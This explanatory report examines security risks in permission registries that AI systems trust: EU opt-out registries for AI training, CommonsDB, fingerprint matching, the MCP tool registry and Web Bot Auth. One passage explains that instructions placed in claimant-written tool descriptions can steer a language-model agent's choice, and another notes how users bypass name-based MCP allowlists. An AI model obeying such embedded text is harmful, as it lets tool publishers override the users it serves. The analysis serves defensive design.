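# Security risks of centralized permission registries that AI systems trust

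## What a permission registry is and what an AI system assumes when it trusts one

A permission registry is a database that records who allows or forbids what, or whom its operator vouches for. The operator is someone other than the people or systems that use its answers. A company assembling training data can check whether a photographer has refused AI training. An agent, meaning a language model that takes actions through software, can check whether a tool comes from the company named on it. A website can check whether an automated visitor belongs to the operator it names. In each case, a claimant asks the registry to record something, and a relying party later reads the record and acts on it, usually with no person watching.

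Most of these registries are new, and some are only proposals. EU copyright law lets anyone mine lawfully accessible works for text and data, including for AI training, unless the rightsholder has opted out. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to find and respect those opt-outs, but *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) notes that no harmonised standard defines how to make one. *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to the European Commission from the open-licensing nonprofit Creative Commons, proposes a standard and an EU registry. A Commission study had already found such a registry feasible and called for a pilot, according to *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs* (Preiss, July 2026).

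### One lookup from start to finish

Ines Varga, an invented photographer, has posted a picture of a flooded market on her own website and does not want anyone to train AI on it. The steps below follow the workflow in the Commission's study, as Wolters Kluwer's *TDM registry* describes it. Some details come from CommonsDB, an EU-funded prototype that instead records which works anyone may freely reuse.

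1. Varga submits a claim. A program on her computer derives a content fingerprint from the picture, a code computed from the file itself, which lets software match copies that carry no label. She sends the registry this code and her refusal. She adds a digital signature, a value made with a secret key; anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the key's holder signed and that nothing has changed since. The picture itself never leaves her computer.
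2. The registry checks what it can. It can confirm that the signature fits the key and that the key belongs to her account. It can also run a control check, for example by asking her to place a given code on her website. Whether she took the photograph is another matter. The EU registry would not "adjudicate ownership", according to the study, which Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study* quotes.
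3. The registry publishes a record. CommonsDB, as Keller, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *CommonsDB feasibility study Part 1*, describe it, keeps the full declaration in one store and puts a thin extract in the public registry that machines query. An outside authority adds a timestamp, and other organizations can run synchronized copies.
4. A relying party queries. Months later a crawler collects the picture from a travel blog, which has renamed and compressed it and stripped out the data field with Varga's name. The developer's pipeline computes a fingerprint from this copy and sends it to the registry. Back come a near match and a refusal.
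5. The pipeline drops the file.

At the last step, the pipeline's only information about Varga and her picture is a code, a similarity score and a field that reads "not allowed".

A label inside the file would be simpler, but websites routinely strip labels to make images load faster or to protect privacy, as Nottingham (2024) notes in *On Opting Out of Copyright*. According to *Content ARCs* (2025), this is why it is common to keep a second copy of such data in a registry and find it by fingerprint. A registry also lets Varga change her mind, because she can edit one record and the new answer applies to every copy of the picture. This creates a security problem, because an edit by anyone else would also apply to every copy.

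### What has to be true for the answer to be right

The pipeline's decision is correct only if several things hold at once:

- The claimant is the person or organization it claims to be. An impersonated claimant breaks this condition: somebody registers as Varga, or as her agency, and sets her pictures to "allowed".
- The claimant has the entitlement, the actual right to make the declaration. A false ownership declaration breaks it. A man using his own real name registers Varga's picture as his.
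- The record is unaltered and current, and it matches this item. Registry poisoning attacks this condition, either by getting false or altered records into the registry or by taking over whatever a correct record points to.
- The relying party can reach the registry. A single point of failure puts this at risk, and the system must then either proceed (fail open) or refuse (fail closed) without knowing anything about the picture.

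These failures overlap, since an impersonator who gets through also leaves a false record. It still helps to distinguish them, because different checks detect them.

Records can also fail to match with no attacker involved. The Commission's study says fingerprints can recognise a work across formats and in near-identical copies. Keller and colleagues, who are building on the same fingerprint standard, are more careful. They say the codes identify files and can signal that two files are similar, but cannot by themselves establish that both are copies of one work. Bitkom's *TDM opt-out solutions* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry association, calls the method outdated and prone to false matches. This is weak evidence about how often matching fails, because Bitkom gives no error rates and its members include companies that would have to run the checks. Bitkom is right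 that scale matters, though. If one file in ten thousand wrongly matched somebody's refusal (an invented rate), a pipeline checking two billion images would throw out 200,000 that nobody had refused.

A work can be in the public domain in one country and under copyright in another, so two contradictory registry records may both be true, as Keller and colleagues acknowledge. By January 2026, the CommonsDB registry held more than 250,000 declarations. It detects conflicts and asks the organizations that supplied the records to make corrections, according to McCarthy and Keller's *CommonsDB Feasibility Study* (2026). No central body arbitrates, so until a supplier acts, the relying party has to choose which record to follow.

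Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions*, consider slightly different conditions for registries of agents. They ask how to verify that an agent is what it claims to be, how to know that nobody has tampered with its advertised capabilities, and how to revoke access once trust is gone. They do not ask about entitlement. Omitting it is reasonable where a publisher describes its own product, but entitlement is the hardest part of Varga's case.

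Registry operators promise much less than the people who rely on them assume. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting language models to outside tools, which are offered by programs called MCP servers. The launch announcement for the official MCP registry (Model Context Protocol, 2025) described it as a "single source of truth" and, further down, as a place for publishers' "self-reported information". The registry's terms of service (Model Context Protocol, 2025) do not guarantee accuracy, safety or availability, and urge users to evaluate each server themselves. An agent that automatically picks a tool skips that evaluation unless someone has built it in.

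### Identity, control, entitlement and safety

Most confusion about registries comes from mistaking a check of one fact for a check of another. The relevant facts are who the claimant is, which account or domain it controls, what it has a right to declare, and whether what it offers is safe to use.

A web certificate can confirm that someone controls a domain without confirming who they are. A certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a named web domain, and a certificate authority is an organization that browsers trust to issue such statements. For the basic kind, the authority checks only that the applicant controls the domain. Let's Encrypt (2015), an authority that issues free certificates, explained that they carry no information about who runs a site, though many people believe they do. Fraudsters exploit that belief. Let's Encrypt issued 15,270 certificates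 containing the word "PayPal" in about a year, according to Slashdot's *Over 14K 'Let's Encrypt' SSL Certificates Issued To PayPal Phishing Sites*, which relays an analysis by Vincent Lynch of The SSL Store. From a sample of 1,000 domains, Lynch estimated that 96.7% of the certificates went to phishing sites. The check worked as intended, since the fraudsters did control those domains. Inspecting the sites first would not have helped much either. Netcraft, a security company, observes that an automated system will probably issue the certificate before the fraudster uploads the phishing page.

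Confirming who signed a claim does not confirm that the signer owns the rights. Bitkom makes this point about C2PA, a standard for attaching signed statements of origin to media files. The problem is greatest for composite works, where one file contains several people's material. Rights claims can be wrong even when nothing is forged. Downes, who writes about online learning, says there are many cases of people putting open licences on content they do not own. CommonsDB limits this risk by admitting only suppliers it trusts, but Keller and colleagues concede that it cannot independently verify what those suppliers declare.

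A person can also be entitled to set permissions for a work without controlling the site where it appears. Varga owns the copyright in her picture on the travel blog, but she cannot place a code on the blog's domain. A registry that accepted only control checks would reject her registration for that copy and accept the blogger's.

Verifying who published a tool does not establish that the tool is safe. The official MCP registry ties each server's name to a GitHub account or web domain that the publisher has shown it controls, but it leaves security scanning to the sites that host the code and the marketplaces that reuse the listings, according to its Model Context Protocol documentation. A publisher can therefore list a badly flawed or hostile tool under its own verified name, and the registry's record will still be accurate. Even the strictest website certificates, called "extended validation"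 certificates, have this limit. The issuing authority must investigate the legal entity behind a website, but the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Extended Validation Guidelines* (2026) expressly disclaim any assurance that the entity is honest, obeys the law or is safe to do business with.

### False permission and false refusal

A registry can make two kinds of error, which harm different people. A false permission is an answer of "allowed" when the correct answer is "not allowed", and a false refusal is the reverse.

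A false permission for training data harms the rightsholder, who has little chance of undoing the harm. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) argues that opting out has no effect once a model has trained on a work, and that nobody can trace the original owner once later models train on that model's output. Nottingham adds that an opt-out regime leaves the rightsholder to discover the misuse and to prove that the opt-out was in place when the crawler visited. A timestamped registry record would help a good deal with the proof but not with the discovery, because there is no easy way to query a model for one particular picture.

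A false refusal hurts the developer, who loses usable material, and any owner who wanted the work included or hoped to license it. Losing one picture hardly matters, but losing many might. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief funded by Meta, argues that countries with restrictive rules lose the chance to develop models that understand their own language and culture, and that every rule trades developers' gains against rightsholders'. The brief is about laws, but many false opt-outs, or a fingerprint match set too loosely, would shift the same trade-off without any legislature deciding to. False refusals are at least easier to repair, since a developer can put the material back for the next model.

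If a registry wrongly permits a harmful tool, the person or company whose agent runs it suffers the harm. An honest developer loses customers if the registry wrongly refuses their tool. A website that wrongly admits an agent exposes its own pages and its users' accounts, but wrongly turning an agent away inconveniences whoever sent it.

Whether a failure produces a false permission or a false refusal depends on what a missing record means, so no way of failing is safe for every registry. In an opt-out registry, a missing record counts as permission unless the owner has refused by some other route, so deleting Varga's record produces a false permission and forging a refusal produces a false refusal. In a list of approved tools, a missing entry means the tool is not allowed, so deleting an entry blocks a good tool and forging one lets in a bad tool.

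### Who is relying on the answer

A training pipeline processes files in batches, so it can wait out a registry's downtime, and a developer can have it repeat the lookups before training starts. But it won't detect a suspicious answer unless an engineer has written a test for it. If the registry suddenly lists one claimant as the owner of ten thousand photographs by different people, a pipeline without such a test will discard them all.

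Even when a registry's record of a tool is correct, an agent may run a different tool under the same name. GitHub, the code-hosting company, offers businesses a "Registry only" setting that restricts its Copilot coding assistant to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers in a chosen registry. Microsoft's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, registries, and allow lists* describes such a registry as the source of truth about available servers. However, GitHub's *MCP server usage in your company* recommends another method, because "Registry only" matches servers only by name or ID and users can get around it by editing a configuration file. GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) likewise treats a server's name as a convenience and not as a security control, since users can rename servers.

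According to the MCP documentation, marketplaces are expected to copy new listings about once an hour. If the maintainers remove a malicious server, an agent could still find it in a marketplace's copy until the next update.

A website deciding whether to admit an agent has the least time, often a fraction of a second. A registry operator that sees every query could also learn which agents visit which sites. Singh and colleagues include leaks of access patterns among the problems an agent registry has to prevent, and Creative Commons wants privacy safeguards in any scheme for identifying bots.

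A language model that reads the registry's answer as text is the most vulnerable kind of client. Ordinary software compares one field with an expected value and ignores the rest. A model reads the whole entry, including the name and description that the claimant wrote, and cannot reliably tell which parts the registry checked. A description that praises the tool or contains an instruction can therefore influence the model's choice, even when the registry has correctly verified the publisher's account.

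### Certificates, domain names and takedown notices

AI registries have a short record of attacks, so much of the evidence has to come from three older systems: web certificates, domain names and DMCA takedown notices. A domain registry keeps the authoritative list of names under one ending, as EURid does for .eu, and a registrar sells those names and passes its customers' changes to the registry. A DMCA takedown notice, named after the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, is a copyright owner's formal demand that an online service remove a copy. A service that complies promptly keeps its legal protection against damages.

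These systems are fair comparisons because they all take more claims from strangers than people can carefully review, check something easier to verify than the fact that matters, and let others act on the result. People have also been attacking them for profit for more than two decades.

The differences mostly make the AI registries' job harder. A basic certificate attests to control of a domain, which a control check tests directly, but no test on the network can reveal who took a photograph. A domain registry's record largely creates the right it describes, because the holder of a name is, for practical purposes, whoever the record lists until a court or dispute panel decides otherwise. Varga owned her copyright before any registry recorded it, so a registry can only report her ownership, correctly or not. Browsers also compare domain names exactly, while a fingerprint lookup depends on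 a similarity threshold that somebody chose.

Takedown notices are the closest comparison for how a permission registry establishes entitlement, since they also rely on a claimant's assertion of ownership. But the sender must declare under penalty of perjury that it is authorised to act for the owner, and the person whose material was removed can file a counter-notice to get it restored. Each notice also goes to a single service, while a registry entry reaches every relying party that consults it. If an entry wrongly permits training, a counter-notice cannot remove the picture from a model that has already been trained on it.

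## Registries that record whether AI may use a work

Article 4(3) of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets rightsholders opt their works out of AI training. They must reserve a work expressly and "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means for material online. A developer then needs authorisation to train on the work. The AI Act's duty to find and obey these reservations, set out in Article 53(1)(c), took effect on 2 August 2025, according to the Commission consultation to which the digital-policy think tank Open Future (2026) responded.

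Signatories to the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models commit, under Measure 1.3, to obey robots.txt, a text file in which a website's owner lists what crawlers should not access. They also commit to follow other protocols that a standards body has adopted or that an EU-level process has agreed on. Protocols agreed through the EU-level process should be state of the art, technically implementable and widely adopted by rightsholders across different creative sectors, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*. A new registry will have difficulty meeting the last condition, since rightsholders have little reason to register before developers commit to checking it.

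The European Commission held a workshop on opt-out protocols on 2 June 2026, according to CEPIC's *European Commission Publishes Summary Report Following TDM Opt-Out Protocol Workshop* (2026). The Disruptive Competition Project's *Copyright & AI* (2026) reports that participants disagreed and the Commission delayed the second workshop. The project belongs to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, and complains that the Commission left out technology trade associations.

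The courts may not settle the matter soon either. In a Hungarian publisher's case against Google, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advised the EU's Court of Justice on 3 November that the questions about AI training are hypothetical and so inadmissible, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles. The Court does not have to follow the opinion, but if it does, this case will leave developers without a binding answer on training.

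### The case for looking refusals up by content

The argument for a central opt-out registry starts with the fact that labels inside files get lost. Even the Disruptive Competition Project, which opposes new opt-out schemes, accepts this. It argues that preserving labels would take a "disruptive overhaul of web architecture" and that anyone can alter the ones that remain. But it concludes that developers should rely on robots.txt, which is stored on the website rather than in the file, so compressing a picture does not remove it.

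The registry's supporters reply that owners can't control copies of their work on other sites. Ines Varga, the invented photographer, can refuse crawlers on her own site, but the travel blog's robots.txt governs the copy on the blog. Robots.txt may be enough for a newspaper whose articles mostly stay on its own pages, but it does much less for a photographer whose pictures spread to other sites.

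With a fingerprint lookup, unlike with robots.txt, a developer learns of Varga's refusal only after copying the file, because it needs the file to compute the fingerprint. Wolters Kluwer explains that the Commission's study includes a second kind of lookup to address this. Before crawling a website, developers would check whether it is on a list of sites that have opted out. That list would not use fingerprints, so it would not protect the copy on the blog.

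Supporters also argue that developers face conflicting signals, which the study, as quoted by Pinsent Masons, found "heterogeneous and sometimes contradictory". For example, a site can refuse all mining through the TDM Reservation Protocol, a publishers' opt-out format, while its robots.txt admits OpenAI's crawler. One objection is that a registry adds another signal. *CommonsDB, ISCC, Spaghetti, and Meatballs*, by an engineer at Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes a large free archive of web pages, calls the proposal "a meatball on top of the spaghetti" of existing opt-outs, though a potentially useful one.

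A registry could still resolve some contradictions. If the blog's robots.txt allows crawling but Varga has refused training in the registry, her refusal should prevail, because the blogger has no right to license her picture. A developer can apply that rule only if it trusts that the person who registered the picture owns it.

The three premises are sound but do not establish the conclusion. They show that a refusal should be findable from a copy of the work, but not that software can match copies reliably, that the claimants will be the right people, or that one central body has to run the lookup.

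A registry also has to stay optional. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, bars countries from making copyright protection depend on formalities such as registration. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) accordingly describes the registry as complementary and says the Commission does not want the treaty to be circumvented. A developer that finds no record of a work therefore still has to check the other signals.

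### Spawning's registry and ai.txt

Spawning, a company that artists and technologists founded in 2022, built an early opt-out registry for AI training, the Do Not Train Registry. It works on individual images and web addresses:

1. An artist looks for her pictures in a searchable collection of training images, or flags them with a browser extension as she comes across them.
2. The registry records her refusal against the address of each image.
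3. A developer with a list of images to download sends the addresses to the registry.
4. The developer skips the addresses that come back as refused.

Spawning's other tool, ai.txt, is a file that a website's owner places on the site to say which kinds of media developers may use for training. Spawning intended developers to read it when they download the media. Some large training sets are lists of links, and a developer may download the pictures years after somebody compiled the list, so reading the file at download lets an owner who has changed her mind in between still refuse.

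Both tools depend on location. If Varga registers the picture at her own web address, a developer who finds it on the travel blog will get no match. Varga would have to find and register each copy separately.

Bitkom assessed both tools in January 2026. Its most serious criticism is that the registry has no robust check of identity or ownership, so anyone could register somebody else's content. Bitkom cites no case of this, but if its description is right, an impersonator needs no technical skill. Bitkom also objects that checking items one at a time does not scale to the whole web, and it reports downtime. It considers ai.txt redundant because robots.txt already blocks crawlers by location, and it finds the categories vague because it is unclear whether "AI training" and "use in datasets" cover the same thing.

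### The registry in the Commission's study

Capgemini España and Visionary Analytics, a Lithuanian research firm, won the contract for the feasibility study in April 2025. The European Commission's tender notice, *Study to assess the feasibility of a central registry* (2025), listed an estimated value of €300,000 for the study alone. The contractors combined desk research with interviews, a survey and a workshop, and the Commission published the result in July 2026.

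*Reflecting on the CommonsDB Final Conference* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the study recommends a hybrid design. The EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO), which registers EU trade marks and designs, would run a central layer that answers lookups. Other organisations, perhaps national bodies or collective management organisations (which license works on behalf of many authors), would take in the registrations. A songwriter might register through the society that already collects her royalties, while a developer would query only the central layer.

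According to Wolters Kluwer, registration should be open to any rightsholder, from an individual to a large company. A publisher could import its catalogue in bulk through a software interface, and an individual could fill in a form. Records could also carry the identifiers that each industry already uses, such as ISBNs for books, and those identifiers would remain authoritative.

This arrangement makes identity checks uneven unless someone sets a common minimum. A collecting society has contracts and payment details for its members, while an organization that receives a web form from a freelance photographer may have only an email address. Developers would see both registrations through the same central service, so a dishonest claimant would register through whichever organization checked least.

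The study also covers redress, dispute resolution and several cost scenarios. The registry's redress procedure could correct or suspend a record, but a court or some other body would have to decide who owns the work. The registry would not store works or host a licensing marketplace. Preiss reported that the pilot the study calls for would test the central search tool, connected to industry or national bodies.

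All of this rests on one fingerprint, the International Standard Content Code (ISCC), an open standard that the International Organization for Standardization adopted in 2024. An ISCC combines several codes, each of which captures something different about a file:

- The meta-code comes from descriptive information such as a title, where there is any.
- The content-code comes from the picture, sound or text itself, and similar content produces similar codes.
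- The semantic-code is meant to capture similarity of meaning.
- The data-code comes from the file's raw bytes.
- The instance-code is an integrity check, for confirming that two files are identical.

The travel blog posted a compressed copy of Varga's file, so the instance-codes differ, and the pipeline can match the two files only if their content-codes are close enough. If the blog had posted the file untouched, the instance-codes would agree and there would be almost no doubt about the match.

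### CommonsDB's signed declarations

CommonsDB uses the same fingerprint to record works that anyone may reuse. Its builders registered about 6.5 million works in 18 months, exceeding the target of five million. Open Future led the project with Liccium, a company that builds tools on the ISCC, along with two heritage and Wikimedia organizations and a university law institute.

A declaration follows much the same steps as Varga's claim. Instead of a refusal, the supplier, such as a museum, attaches a link to a standard Creative Commons licence or to the Public Domain Mark, a label for works free of known copyright. It then signs the declaration with a key linked to its web domain.

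McCarthy reports that the signatures also rely on qualified certificates under the EU's electronic identification rules. These certificates are a stronger check than a link to a domain, because a supervised provider has to verify the organization's identity.

That check is also hard to extend to more claimants. *From a Registry to a Registry Ecosystem* (Downes, 2026) quotes the project's strategy paper as saying that "identity is the hard part" and that qualified credentials "remain rare" among institutions with relevant collections. If most museums and archives lack these credentials, most freelance photographers probably do too. An opt-out registry open to every rightsholder would have to accept weaker proof or turn away many genuine owners.

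CommonsDB avoided most of this difficulty by being selective about its suppliers. All 6.5 million declarations came from five organizations: Europeana, Wikimedia Sverige, the Rijksmuseum, the National Gallery of Denmark and the Netherlands Institute for Sound and Vision. These organizations have reputations to protect and little to gain from lying. The system verifies only who made the declarations, although the project calls the declarations themselves "verified". The suppliers averaged 1.3 million declarations each, too many for anyone to have researched each work's copyright individually.

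The CommonsDB pilot is good evidence that a fingerprint registry can run with millions of records, but much weaker evidence about how one would handle fraud, because the pilot was never open to strangers with a motive to cheat.

### How similarity matching goes wrong

Wolters Kluwer says the ISCC can recognise a work after cropping or minor edits. To do this, the software has to accept codes that are close but not identical, and some of those will belong to other works. Even if only one query in a million produces a wrong match, a developer that checks five billion files will get 5,000 wrong matches.

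The error rate depends on both the threshold and the size of the registry. Consider a simplified fingerprint of 64 bits, each a 0 or a 1, and suppose that unrelated pictures produce bits as random as coin flips. The software counts the positions at which two codes differ and declares a match if the count is no higher than a threshold *k*. The chance that two unrelated pictures match is then the number of 64-bit codes within *k* differences of a given code, divided by the number of all possible codes:

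*p* = [C(64,0) + C(64,1) + … + C(64,*k*)] / 2⁶⁴

Here C(64,*i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* positions out of 64. Checking five billion files against 6.5 million records means 32.5 quadrillion comparisons. Multiplying that by *p* gives the expected number of wrong matches:

| Differences allowed (*k*) | Expected wrong matches |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 4 |
| 4 | about 1,200 |
| 6 | about 147,000 |
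| 8 | about 9 million |

Raising the number of allowed differences from four to eight multiplies the wrong matches by about 7,500. A registry with ten times as many records would produce ten times as many wrong matches at the same threshold, so a setting that works in a pilot may be too loose for a full registry. Longer codes would greatly reduce wrong matches. But the codes of real pictures will tend to be closer together than chance would suggest, because many pictures share a layout, such as a bright sky above a dark foreground or one product on a white background.

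A stricter threshold reduces wrong matches but misses more genuine copies. If the blog had cropped Varga's picture heavily and put a caption across it, the code might fall outside the threshold. The pipeline would then find no refusal and might train on the picture.

Whether a wrong match or a missed match is worse depends on what the registry records. In an opt-out registry, a wrong match causes a false refusal, and a missed match can cause a false permission. The effects are reversed in CommonsDB, which lists freely reusable works. If Varga's picture wrongly matches a museum photograph that anyone may reuse, the developer gets a false permission, whereas a missed match only means the developer loses a usable file. To protect owners, an opt-out registry should therefore match loosely and a registry of free works should match strictly, even though both use the same fingerprint.

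Whatever the threshold, the software may measure similarity accurately and still identify the wrong owner. This can happen when two photographers take nearly identical pictures from the same viewpoint, since each owns only their own picture, or when a collage contains several people's work in one file.

### Objections from developers and publishers

Bitkom's criticism of the ISCC came six months before the Commission's study and concerned an opt-out protocol from Liccium. It also applies to the study's design, which uses the same fingerprint. Besides false matches, Bitkom objects that nobody has properly defined the threshold for treating two files as equivalent, and that matching files across the open web requires a lot of computing power from both rightsholders and developers.

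At CommonsDB's final conference, Sebastian Posth of Liccium demonstrated a complete local copy of the registry that ran on ordinary hardware such as a Mac mini and returned lookups without delay. This largely resolves the complaint about waiting for a remote server, but only partly resolves the objection about computing power. Billions of files would still need to be fingerprinted, and an opt-out registry for all of Europe's creative industries would hold far more than 6.5 million records. Bitkom's objection about thresholds stands until a registry publishes the threshold it uses and the errors that result. Public ISCC benchmarks exist, so the effect of a threshold can be measured.

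Bitkom's point that a signature does not prove ownership is the hardest to answer. Bitkom adds that signatures also cannot resolve competing claims, and warns of a registry "centralizing inaccurate rights data". The Commission's study does not really dispute this, because it does not make the registry responsible for establishing ownership.

Bitkom represents more than 2,300 companies, including almost all the global technology firms, and many of them would save money if robots.txt remained the main signal. That interest shows in its assessment, which faults Spawning's registry for offering no finer control than robots.txt but does not explain how robots.txt would help an owner whose picture is on someone else's website. The Disruptive Competition Project does not address this problem either. It wants the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains many of the internet's technical standards,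 to extend robots.txt so that owners can express more detailed preferences, but this would not make Varga's preferences apply to the blog.

Bitkom also argues from low uptake. Its *Technical TDM Opt Out Solutions* concludes that none of the seven schemes it examined has achieved significant adoption. That is a fair reason not to make any of them compulsory immediately, but a poor test of whether a design works, because few owners will bother with an opt-out that developers have not agreed to read.

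In *EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry*, STM, the trade association for academic and professional publishers, accepts that a registry would make refusals easier to express and find. But STM says it would be expensive to build and maintain, though it gives no cost figure, and would not resolve whether AI companies comply. STM's members want to sell licences for AI training, and a refusal is worth money to them only if developers respect it.

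The legal reply is that compliance is already compulsory. The EU's AI Office supervises every provider of general-purpose models, including those that have not signed the Code of Practice, and its enforcement powers began in August 2026. Enforcement would still need evidence. A central lookup service could log which developers queried it, but not whether they then dropped the files. If developers run lookups on local copies, as CommonsDB allows, the operator does not see the queries. Local copies are faster and more private, so the EU may have to choose between those advantages and an easy way to audit developers. STM is right that the registry does not solve this problem by itself.

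### Where the EU and the UK stand

The Commission has moved from studying an opt-out registry to planning a trial. In July it said only that it would consider next steps, according to *New study on the establishment of an EU-level text and data mining*, a notice from the Greek copyright office (OPI). At the CommonsDB conference on 14 September, Krzysztof Nichczynski of the Commission announced plans for a pilot with the EUIPO. The Commission is also reviewing the 2019 directive, and its consultation on copyright and AI closed on 3 November, according to its notice *La Commission sollicite un retour d’information sur les défis*. For now, no EU law requires developers to consult a registry.

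CommonsDB has finished its pilot without settling who should run the registry in the long term. Open Future's *CommonsDB Final Conference* (2026) says that building it "turned out to be the easier part". In *From a Registry to a Registry Ecosystem*, Keller and Posth (2026) propose many separate registries, close to the institutions that know the works. The EUIPO would certify them and combine their records into one authoritative view. Keller and Posth argue that such institutions can verify claims, correct errors and answer for what they publish. This is plausible for museums, but it is less clear who would do this for an unaffiliated photographer like Varga. The two EU-commissioned studies of 2026 left the question of governance open.

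In December 2024 the UK government favoured an opt-out system much like the EU's and considered a "do not train" registry as one way to run it. It has since shelved the plan while it gathers more evidence. According to Pinsent Masons, respondents to the government's consultation objected that individuals and small businesses could not opt out across every platform and copy. A fingerprint registry is meant to solve that problem.

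## Registries that vouch for agents and tools

Deciding who is entitled to register an entry is less of a problem in a registry of agents or tools than in an opt-out registry. It is harder to determine whether a product is safe to use.

Suppose a company called Larkfield sells international train tickets and owns the domain larkfield.example. It offers a booking tool for other people's agents and runs its own agent, which visits rail operators' websites. Larkfield uses its real name everywhere and forges nothing, but it sells its passengers' passport numbers to a data broker.

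### The official MCP registry

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets developers connect language models to outside tools without writing a separate connection for each pairing. Its documentation compares it to a USB-C port, according to InfoQ's *Introducing the MCP Registry* (2025). The application that runs the model, such as a chat program, connects to an MCP server and receives a list of tools with descriptions. If a traveller asks for a train to Vienna, the model can pick Larkfield's tool and supply the date and destination. The application then sends the request to the server and passes the reply back to the model. Anthropic, which created MCP, counted more than 10,000 active public servers in December 2025, according to Darinor's *How to Vet an MCP Server Before You Install It* (2026). Schipper's *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (2026) covers 74,101 servers.

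An entry in the official registry is a short file that gives the server's name, its location, instructions for running it and a description. The registry holds no code. Larkfield's entry could point to a package on npm, a public store of JavaScript code, or to a server on Larkfield's own computers. If it points to Larkfield's server, Larkfield can change what the tool does without editing the entry.

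The first part of the name is the namespace, which shows the account or domain behind the entry. It depends on which control check the publisher passes, as the Model Context Protocol documentation on authentication explains. Larkfield could use the Domain Name System (DNS), where a domain's owner can publish short text records:

1. Larkfield creates a pair of keys and puts the public one in a DNS record for larkfield.example.
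2. Larkfield's publishing program signs the current time with the secret key.
3. The registry looks up the record and checks the signature against the public key.
4. Larkfield can now publish under names that begin with its domain written backwards, such as example.larkfield/tickets.

Larkfield could instead put the public key in a file at a fixed address on its website, and the registry would fetch the file over HTTP. Larkfield could also log in with a GitHub account, which would give it names that begin with "io.github" followed by its username.

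The DNS check is stronger than the HTTP check because it requires control of the domain's own records. The HTTP check requires only the ability to place a file on the web server, which an outside web designer might also have. Both checks lead to the same kind of name, so a relying party that sees "example.larkfield" cannot tell which one Larkfield passed. An owner who replaces a stolen key also has to delete the old DNS record, because the registry tries every valid key it finds in DNS.

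The registry has already tightened its GitHub check so that only an organization's owners can publish under its name. Previously, any member could potentially publish or overwrite servers in the organization's name. The standard login command cannot read anyone's role in an organization, so even owners currently have to use an access token or GitHub's automation service to publish.

### Copies and moderation

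MCP's maintainers do not intend applications to read the official registry directly. Marketplaces copy its data and can add ratings or select entries, and companies can build private registries from it, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation. So a user will usually find Larkfield's tool in someone else's catalogue, whose operator may not have checked it. If an employer restricts its coding assistant to the tools in one catalogue, listing a tool there effectively gives it permission to run.

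Users of Model Context Protocol registry data should assume "minimal-to-no moderation", according to the registry's moderation policy. The maintainers promise to remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that do not work, but they will not remove buggy servers or servers with security vulnerabilities. The registry's launch announcement also listed impersonation of legitimate services as a ground for removal, but the policy does not.

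This policy is reasonable for a community project that cannot review tens of thousands of programs, but it protects users only if the code hosts and marketplaces do the checking. Neither has a dependable automatic test. Schipper cites a July 2026 study in which existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky, a result the researchers called unreliable. His own scanner puts 63% in its lowest risk band.

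When the maintainers remove an entry, they mark it as "deleted", but its details usually stay readable through the registry's interface, and each marketplace decides whether to drop its copy. A publisher who thinks the maintainers made a mistake can appeal on GitHub.

The official Model Context Protocol registry is still in preview. It launched in September 2025, and its developers froze the interface a month later to keep it stable, according to *Model Context Protocol Registry*, a page on a personal notes site. The official documentation still warns that the registry's data may be reset before general release. After a reset, a company that allows only tools listed in the registry could wrongly block legitimate ones.

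Larkfield's valid entry proves that its publisher passed a check for control of larkfield.example, but not that the tool matches its description or that Larkfield protects the passport numbers. Scanning the code would probably not help, because Larkfield sells the numbers from its own computers after the tool has correctly booked the ticket.

### How an agent signs its requests

Larkfield's own agent has to identify itself to the websites it visits. Many agents do this with a User-Agent string, a name sent with each request, or with a published list of their network addresses. Anyone can copy the name, and an agent's addresses often belong to a cloud provider that rents them out. Web Bot Auth adds a digital signature. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), describe how it works:

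1. Larkfield publishes its public key at a fixed address on its domain.
2. Its agent signs part of each request with the secret key and states where to find the public one.
3. The rail operator's website fetches the public key, checks the signature and keeps a copy of the key for later visits.
4. The website decides whether to admit, slow down or block the agent.

A valid signature proves that someone who holds a key published at that address signed the covered part of the request. Meunier and Major state that it does not establish who runs the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. Larkfield's agent would pass the signature check. If rail operators blocked its domain, Larkfield could set up another one, and the protocol does not try to prevent this. Meunier and Major designed it for honest operators who want websites to recognise them from one visit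 to the next.

Even an honest operator gets limited protection, because an agent can meet the draft standard by signing the website's domain without signing the particular page or the content it sends. Anyone who observes such a request could reuse the signature elsewhere on the same site until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours, and agents can reduce the risk by signing more of the request.

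The protocol also has no way to revoke a key. If a thief stole Larkfield's key, Larkfield could only take down its public key and wait for websites to refresh their copies. In the draft's example, a copy stays valid for a day, so the thief could pass as Larkfield for that long.

Websites can also undermine the scheme. Each website has to store a key together with the address it came from. If it looks up keys without their addresses, it may attribute one operator's request to another operator, who cannot detect or stop this.

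### The signature agent card and the list of key locations

On a first visit, the rail operator's website receives Larkfield's domain and key but no information about its business. In *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026) propose providing more information through signature agent cards and a registry. A signature agent card is a file in which an agent's operator describes the agent. The registry is a plain list of web addresses, each leading to a card or a set of keys. Guerreiro and Meunier work at Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, and Kirazci works at Amazon.

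This proposal is less mature than the signing protocol. An IETF working group has adopted the protocol but not the registry draft, and the draft's 27 October version is still missing parts, including most of its privacy section.

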